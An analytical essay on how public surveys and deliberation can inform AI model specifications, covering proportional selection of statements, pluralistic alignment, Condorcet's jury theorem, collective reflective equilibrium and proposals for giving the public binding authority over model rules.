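Suppose 100 participants choose five statements, so a group needs 20 members to be sure of a place. Sixty people approve the same five statements about safety, 25 approve only a statement about privacy, and 15 approve only one about humour. Picking the most popular statements fills all five places with safety statements and leaves 40 people with none they approve. A proportional method first picks one safety statement and sets aside the 60 people who approve it. It then picks the privacy statement, which has the most support among the other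 40. The 15 people who approve the humour statement are too few to be sure of a place. A stricter version of the condition assigns about 20 people to each statement, which would give the safety group three places.

When selecting only two or three opinions on the controversial questions about protest, a proportional method that also avoided near-duplicates usually left the fewest people unrepresented. With longer selections, a method that simply maximised variety sometimes did better. The opinions in the proportional selections had about as much support across political groups as the most popular opinions. Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a British citizens' assembly, but they haven't yet tried the methods in a live discussion.

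A proportional selection is useful as a report to the drafter but may not work as a specification, because it could include both "Always recommend professional help" and "Never bring up professional help", and no model can follow both. Someone still has to turn the selection into consistent instructions.

### Letting the model's behaviour vary

Developers can also let the model's behaviour reflect disagreement. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of "pluralistic alignment". A model could present several reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopt a perspective chosen by the user (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a population would (distributional pluralism). Distributional pluralism may suit a model that predicts survey results, but in an assistant it would leave to chance whether a grieving user hears about a counsellor, with the odds set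 by public opinion.

A model can present several views in one answer only if it can produce them. Many models don't do so by default, but they can when asked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues checked sets of four answers from the same model and found that, on average, only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. When they asked for four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60 per cent. They didn't test whether users would want all four in a single reply, which would be longer and could give a weak factual claim as much space as a strong one. Presenting several views also wouldn't help when the model has to act, because it can't both send an email and refuse to send it.

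Letting users steer the model within limits fits how many people already think about model behaviour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM's participants often distinguished between what a model should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested". A specification could likewise have the model mention professional help once by default and stop if the user asks, unless there are signs of suicidal intent.

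Steering a model towards particular values depends on training data that contain real alternatives. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four common steering methods, and all of them struggled with ordinary sample answers, even answers from 21 different models, but improved substantially when the samples were deliberately varied. However, user control shifts the disagreement to where the limits should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people were divided over guardrails too, and Kirk and colleagues add that some users want things that may harm them, such as a model that seems human.

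Several defaults, for example one per country, would spare users from changing settings. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups, and the models' scores for toxicity or emotional awareness differed by 3.4 to 5 percentage points depending on whose ratings were used. So group defaults can produce measurably different behaviour. It is doubtful that they would suit people better, because the members of each group agreed so little with one another. A secular user in a religious country might be worse off with a national default than with a global one. The model would also need to be told or infer which group a user belongs to, and participants in Stanford's 2025 forum wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it.

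### Minority views in summaries written by models

Organisers use language models to condense thousands of comments, merge criteria and sort interviews, and these steps can also remove a view that few people hold before anyone applies a voting rule. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI is changing life. Participants said whether they thought their opinion was a minority one. Every model tested produced summaries that represented these minority opinions less well than other opinions.

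Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a short summary can't give a rare opinion as much detail as a common one. Two questions are also too few to show how much would be lost on other subjects. But a drafter who reads only the summary can't tell whether an opinion was rare or absent. Organisers can reduce the risk by selecting participants' own statements, as in the experiments by Hafid and colleagues, and by publishing how many people approved each one. A critique step like the Habermas Machine's could also catch omissions.

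The rule for combining answers needs a similar check. An organiser could apply several rules to the same responses, such as the mean, a majority vote and the lowest support in any group, and publish the results side by side. If every rule favours the same text, the choice of rule matters little. If the results differ, someone has to decide how much weight each group should get. Bachmann and colleagues argue that this decision should be democratic, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would first have to choose a rule for settling disagreements within the council.

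## What survey responses can justify in a specification

Suppose a good sample of people gave stable answers to a clear question, 70 per cent agreed with the proposed rule, and every sensible way of combining the answers favours the same text. The developer still knows only what people said, and needs further premises to conclude that the population wants the behaviour, that the behaviour is right, or that it may adopt the rule because it consulted the public.

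### Wanting an answer for oneself and wanting a rule for everyone

The preference claim needs the least extra support, but a drafter has to know whose conversations the respondents had in mind. An earlier study of self-driving cars by the team behind the Moral Machine, cited by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, shows why. In that study, 76 per cent of participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible in a crash. But when they rated their willingness to buy on a scale from 1 to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. These answers are consistent, because a person can want a rule for all cars and also want their own car to be an exception.

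The same split could appear with chatbots. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents want a model to recommend professional help to anyone who discusses emotional topics, and 60 per cent don't want to receive that recommendation themselves. At least 30 per cent must then want it for others but not for themselves (70 + 60 − 100). Some of them may be thinking of teenagers or a friend in crisis, while others may underestimate how much strangers dislike it too. A survey that asks only whether "AI should recommend professional help" can't distinguish these two groups.

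Survey answers about people's own conversations are a good guide to a default when one user's choice has little effect on others. For example, adults can mostly decide for themselves whether to hear about counsellors. Savulescu and colleagues reject individual choice for self-driving cars because each owner would protect themselves by endangering others. Tailored political persuasion raises a similar problem. Every campaign may want it for its own side and still prefer that nobody had it, so the drafter should ask people what rule should apply to everyone.

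What people do can also differ from what they say. Savulescu and colleagues report that fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women in surveys say they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90 per cent of those who receive the diagnosis do so. Part of this gap may arise because women who would never end a pregnancy for this reason are less likely to take the test. Developers have a great deal of data on behaviour, but that doesn't settle what users prefer either. A user may ask for an honest chatbot and still give flattering answers the highest ratings, and the drafter has to decide which to treat as the user's preference.

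### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Facts about what people want or believe don't entail a moral conclusion by themselves, so getting from "70 per cent agree" to "the model ought to do this" requires a premise about what ought to be done.

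The least controversial premise is that developers ought not to insult or upset users without good reason. If a survey finds that a third of users feel insulted by automatic referrals, the developer has a moral reason to avoid them. The responses matter because they describe an effect on people, so the developer doesn't have to assume that respondents are good at ethics. But other reasons, such as preventing suicides, can outweigh this one.

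That agreement makes a rule right is a much stronger premise, and history counts against it. Savulescu and colleagues point out that beliefs in the subordinate role of women and the superiority of white people were once almost universal. If agreement made a rule right, the first people to condemn slavery would have been wrong until they had persuaded a majority. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) uses similar history to argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms.

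An intermediate view is that widespread agreement is fallible evidence of what is right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes this view of preferences in AI alignment, and adds that someone still needs a procedure for evaluating those preferences and for distinguishing legitimate disagreement from preventable harm. Whether agreement is good evidence depends on how people came to agree.

### When a majority is likely to be right

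The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a large group can be far more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that there are two options, that one of them is correct, and that each voter independently picks it with probability p. For an odd number n of voters,

P(majority correct) = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the number of correct votes averages 510.5 and typically varies by about 16 in either direction. The 501 votes needed for a majority are therefore likely but not certain.

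| Each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% of the time | 42% | 26% | 2% |

More voters make the majority more reliable if people tend to be right, and less reliable if they tend to be wrong. A survey can't show which is the case for a moral question, because nobody has verified correct answers to compare the responses with.

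Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, object that real votes almost never meet the theorem's assumptions. Weaker versions exist, but anyone relying on one must show that its assumptions hold for the question about AI. The main obstacle is shared bias. Suppose people are right 65 per cent of the time on clearly worded questions but only 40 per cent of the time on misleading ones, and three questions in ten are misleading. If their errors were independent, their average accuracy of 57.5 per cent would be enough for the majority in a survey of 1,001 people to be right almost always. With the shared bias, the majority will get nearly every clear question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it will be right only about 70 per cent of the time, and recruiting more people won't help.

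Discussion makes answers less independent, but it may still be worthwhile. If 1,010 people talk in groups of ten and each group votes as one, they cast only 101 independent votes. At 51 per cent accuracy, the majority would be right 58 per cent of the time. If discussion raised each group's accuracy to 55 per cent, the majority would be right 84 per cent of the time, which is better than 1,001 people voting alone at 51 per cent. The case for deliberation as a way to reach the right answer therefore depends on whether it makes people more accurate, and a change of opinion doesn't show that it has.

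The theorem also applies to experts, as Steingrüber and Baum note. If 15 experts were each independently right 60 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 79 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of the 1,001 members of the public. But it is doubtful that ethicists have such an advantage on hard cases, since question order influenced their judgements as much as other people's.

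The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension, because many supporters of public input start from uncertainty about whether moral questions have a single right answer. A supporter could reply that the majority would probably find the answer if there is one, but this makes the moral claim conditional on something the survey can't test. The assumption is safest for factual questions, such as whether people in distress call a helpline after a chatbot gives them the number, but a trial would usually provide better evidence on those than a vote.

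### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use public judgements as evidence without letting them settle a moral question alone. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person using it compares their judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revises both until they fit together. Their collective version uses the public's judgements.

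1. An organiser collects judgements about cases, for example through surveys or citizens' juries.
2. The organiser screens them. This means discarding answers that depend on wording, question order or mood, and checking that respondents understood the case, had time to think and reflect the population. Where possible, the organiser also compares what people say with what they do.
3. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public compare the remaining judgements with the leading ethical theories and with existing principles and guidelines.
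4. They give a judgement more weight the more theories support it. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, they dismiss it, however popular it is.
5. Their proposal then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Public opinion carries more weight where reasonable moral theories disagree than where they converge. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with preferences about self-driving cars, using three theories: a Kantian view, which forbids distinctions between people; utilitarianism, which seeks the most well-being overall; and contractualism, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the accident they would be.

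| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Dismissed |
| Save the young before the old | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |

This example also shows a weakness in the screening. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the Moral Machine preferences as robust, partly because the dataset was huge and the preferences had the same direction in every demographic group. But a huge sample can still be self-selected, and Bigman and Gray had already found that nearly everyone chose to treat men and women equally when given that option. Applying the theories in the third step caught this mistake, but it might not catch a similar mistake about age, because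 two of the theories support favouring the young.

Counting the moral theories that agree has a similar problem to counting votes that aren't independent. Savulescu and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who imagined not knowing who they would be often made utilitarian choices. If contractualism usually agrees with utilitarianism, its agreement adds less support than an independent theory's would. Someone also has to decide which theories count as reasonable, and that choice can determine the result.

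The philosopher John Harris rejects such data altogether. He calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and thinks it outrageous to treat who lives as a matter of preference. Savulescu and colleagues answer that there is no universally accepted theory to use instead, and that ethical theories rely on the intuitions of a handful of philosophers, whose lives and temperaments may be unusual. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the public, but it doesn't show how much weight the public's answers should get.

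In *Reflective equilibrium*, Baderin (2017) would have the public supply only judgements about cases, because philosophers' own judgements are more likely to reflect the principles they already hold. Philosophers would supply the principles and reconcile them with the public's judgements. Baderin treats reflective equilibrium as a way to find moral truth and doubts that it can also produce political legitimacy, because political agreement often depends on leaving deeper differences unexamined, and the method brings them into the open. Savulescu and colleagues want their proposals to be both ethically defensible and politically legitimate, and her argument suggests that they may have to choose between the two.

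The method also gives limited guidance when a popular judgement and a plausible theory conflict. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is "not exactly clear" whether to revise the judgement or the theory. If two theories each fit all but one of the judgements, coherence gives no reason to prefer either. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends the method for language models partly because developers already revise their models in cycles, which would let them correct a bad fit later. That is an advantage over a one-off vote, but developers would need to record why they changed a rule. Otherwise, they could revise the judgement or the theory according to which was inconvenient.

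### Consultation and the power to decide

A company that consults the public treats the answers as advice. OpenAI could refuse its participants' wish for more tailored political content, and had good reasons to. But if a company may reject any answer it dislikes, the rules it adopts rest on its own authority, even when most people agree with them. Bachmann and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment from collective control, which depends on who participates at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome.

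The authority claim would hold only if the participants spoke for the people the rule affects, had an equal say, and knew that their answers would decide the matter. The company would also have to be bound by the result. In every process described so far, the company remained free to ignore the result when it trained its released models.

A developer might reply that it doesn't need the public's permission, any more than a newspaper needs a vote on its style guide. Steingrüber and Baum consider this reply using the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. But if the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, it restricts what the user can do, and whoever set its rules needs a justification.

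They identify four premises behind the argument that only democratic rules can prevent illegitimate coercion: a model's rules can coerce people, this coercion would be unjustified, a democratic process could justify it, and rules written by experts could not avoid the problem. The last premise looks weak if a competitive market lets people switch between models with different values. But switching is less useful when the models are alike, and nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned towards the same values. Switching also doesn't help people affected by a model they never chose, such as a voter who receives a message written by someone else's model.

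### The case for public authority

Supporters of public authority worry about companies imposing values on everyone else. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, whom Steingrüber and Baum quote, warn that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". If nobody can prove which values are correct, a developer needs another way to justify its choice, and giving everyone affected a say is meant to provide a political justification.

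In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good behaviour doesn't guarantee rightful authority. He defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what may stay on the company's platforms, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it can't explain why Meta should have the power to make them. He wants recognised public institutions to set the rules for AI, with reasons that ordinary people can follow and an impartial review for anyone who objects. This account can predict whether people will accept a rule, but people sometimes accept authorities they shouldn't, so their belief doesn't show that the authority is justified.

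*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that publishing Claude's constitution makes it transparent but doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. The paper also cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment as proof that democratic input works. This overstates the result, because all of the participants already followed AI and none of them could approve the final text.

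Two recent proposals would give the public more than an advisory role. Abiri's "Public Constitutional AI" would have members of the public help draft the documents that govern training. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from texts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the submissions and test models trained on the chosen constitutions.

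| Process | Who writes the text | Who chooses it | What happens if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Frazier's council | Companies, researchers and members of the public | 100 randomly selected people | It loses access to federal contracts |
| Abiri's public drafting | Members of the public take part directly | Public institutions | Left open, though a regulator could require compliance |

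Frazier's council would have real power because federal contracts are valuable, and other customers might adopt the same standard. But it would still depend on the texts it received, and a large company can write a serious constitution far more easily than a group of volunteers can. Even if 55 per cent of the country preferred one text to another, a random council of 100 would start with a majority for the less popular text about 13 per cent of the time. The council would also choose only for the United States.

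Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, go further and call for an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider the pace of AI development rather than how models should behave, but their argument for independence applies to both. They doubt that evaluators can reassure a company's rivals when the company engaged them and defined the risk thresholds they use. An assembly would have similar trouble reassuring a developer's critics if the developer funded it, briefed it and gave it a list of questions.

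Existing law is another possible source of public authority. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, transparent, accountable and open to participation, while most alignment methods are not. The argument is persuasive for subjects the law covers, such as discrimination in hiring, but the law gives much less guidance on how a chatbot should speak to someone who is grieving.

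Voters may well want a say in AI's future. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide that future. Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed, launched the organisation that commissioned the poll, and AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about. Even a neutral poll could show only who voters want to decide, and couldn't give authority to any particular council.

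### Objections to public authority, and replies

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He thinks these calls are poorly justified and would leave the task to existing political institutions. A legislature already has elections, courts and an established way to revise its decisions, all of which a new council would have to build. His argument is stronger against constant participation in technical choices than against a binding vote on a few contested defaults that no legislature is likely to consider.

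In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. So some of the dispute may disappear once each side says which decisions it would give to whom.

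Minority rights are a harder problem. Savulescu and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's warning that society can impose its opinions on dissenters even without legal penalties. In his blog post *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, which means finding the majority's true values, organising society around them and pushing minorities to go along. A model that millions of people consult every day could be very effective at applying that pressure. Supporters of public input can reply that an assembly may vote for user choice, and that democracies normally protect rights from majorities. Both replies imply that a public vote shouldn't decide some things.

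Some decisions also need expertise. Few participants can predict how a model will generalise from a rule, and people may vote against their own interests, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. They add that experts may also be biased and disadvantage certain groups, so they suggest hybrids in which experts and the public do different jobs. In *Chain of Alignment*, for example, the public chose the aims and clinicians judged which rules served those aims.

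Democratic processes also face what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. A vote can't justify its own rules, such as who may take part and whether everyone counts equally, and somebody may reasonably reject those rules. Parliaments have the same problem, but people accept them partly because they can remove the members and change the procedures. A council for AI would need something similar before its decisions could have comparable authority.

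A final worry is that consultation makes a company look more legitimate than it is. If a developer can point to thousands of participants, journalists and legislators may lose interest in who holds the power. Abiri fears that people will mistake a company's document for the public institutions it stands in for. But refusing to consult would leave the company with the same power and less information. The better remedy is for developers to describe participants as advisers and publish the suggestions they rejected, as OpenAI did.

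### Rules to keep whatever a survey says

If 80 per cent of respondents wanted a model to help employers avoid hiring women, a developer should still refuse. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* calls for a "floor", a minimum that every output must meet. This floor includes the rule of law but not obedience to every statute. If a law required a model to state a falsehood, no answer could satisfy both that law and the floor.

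There is a strong case for including a rule in the floor if it protects people who would lose the vote, since a majority can't waive other people's rights. Protecting the public's ability to decide later is another good reason to include a rule, because people whom a model has deceived can't give meaningful answers in the next survey. Under Claude's constitution, as Abiri quotes it, the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

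For now, the companies decide which rules these are and where they apply. Abiri points out that Claude's constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, including those Anthropic supplies to the US military. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, but it relied on its contract rather than the constitution. Abiri admires the refusal but argues that such limits shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage. He would leave them to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

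If a developer wants some rules that survey responses can't change, human rights law would give it a list that it didn't write, and an outside body could approve any changes. The list should be short, because every rule on it removes a question from public debate. The developer should publish the list before the survey begins, or participants may believe they are deciding something that the developer has already decided.

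### One rule, three claims

The organisers of Anthropic's 2023 vote removed "The AI should report illegal activity", among other statements, because they thought a constitution couldn't fulfil it. An AI agent that can send emails could now follow this rule, so developers have to take a position on it. Suppose 65 per cent of respondents in an American survey agree with the rule.

To support the preference claim, the organiser would have to find out what people meant by "illegal". Someone who answered with a planned murder in mind may not want a model to report unpaid taxes, or an abortion in a state that bans it. The organiser should also ask whether people would accept the rule for their own conversations. The sample has to include people who don't use AI, because they could be victims of a crime or subjects of a false report. The organiser should give separate results for groups with reason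 to distrust the police.

The moral claim needs evidence that no opinion survey can provide, including how often the model would be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 reveals a serious crime, and the model detects 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In ten million conversations, it would send 950 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 91 per cent of its reports would be false. The developer would also need to know whether people stop seeking help with violent thoughts, how the police treat those whom the model reports, and whether the laws are just. Public judgements, once screened, could then help the developer decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to report in order to stop one serious crime. The developer would also have to test that answer against ethical theories, since most respondents may assume that they will never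 be among the innocent people reported.

To support the authority claim, the developer would need a decision by a body entitled to make it for the people affected. Many countries legally require teachers or doctors to report suspected child abuse, and a legislature could consider a similar duty for AI developers, with limits, penalties and a way to appeal. A binding assembly might also impose such a duty if the law gave it the power. An American survey couldn't authorise a company to report users in another country to that country's police, even if every respondent agreed. If the company adopted the rule because of the 65 per cent, it would be acting on its own authority, and the people it wrongly reported could hold it responsible.
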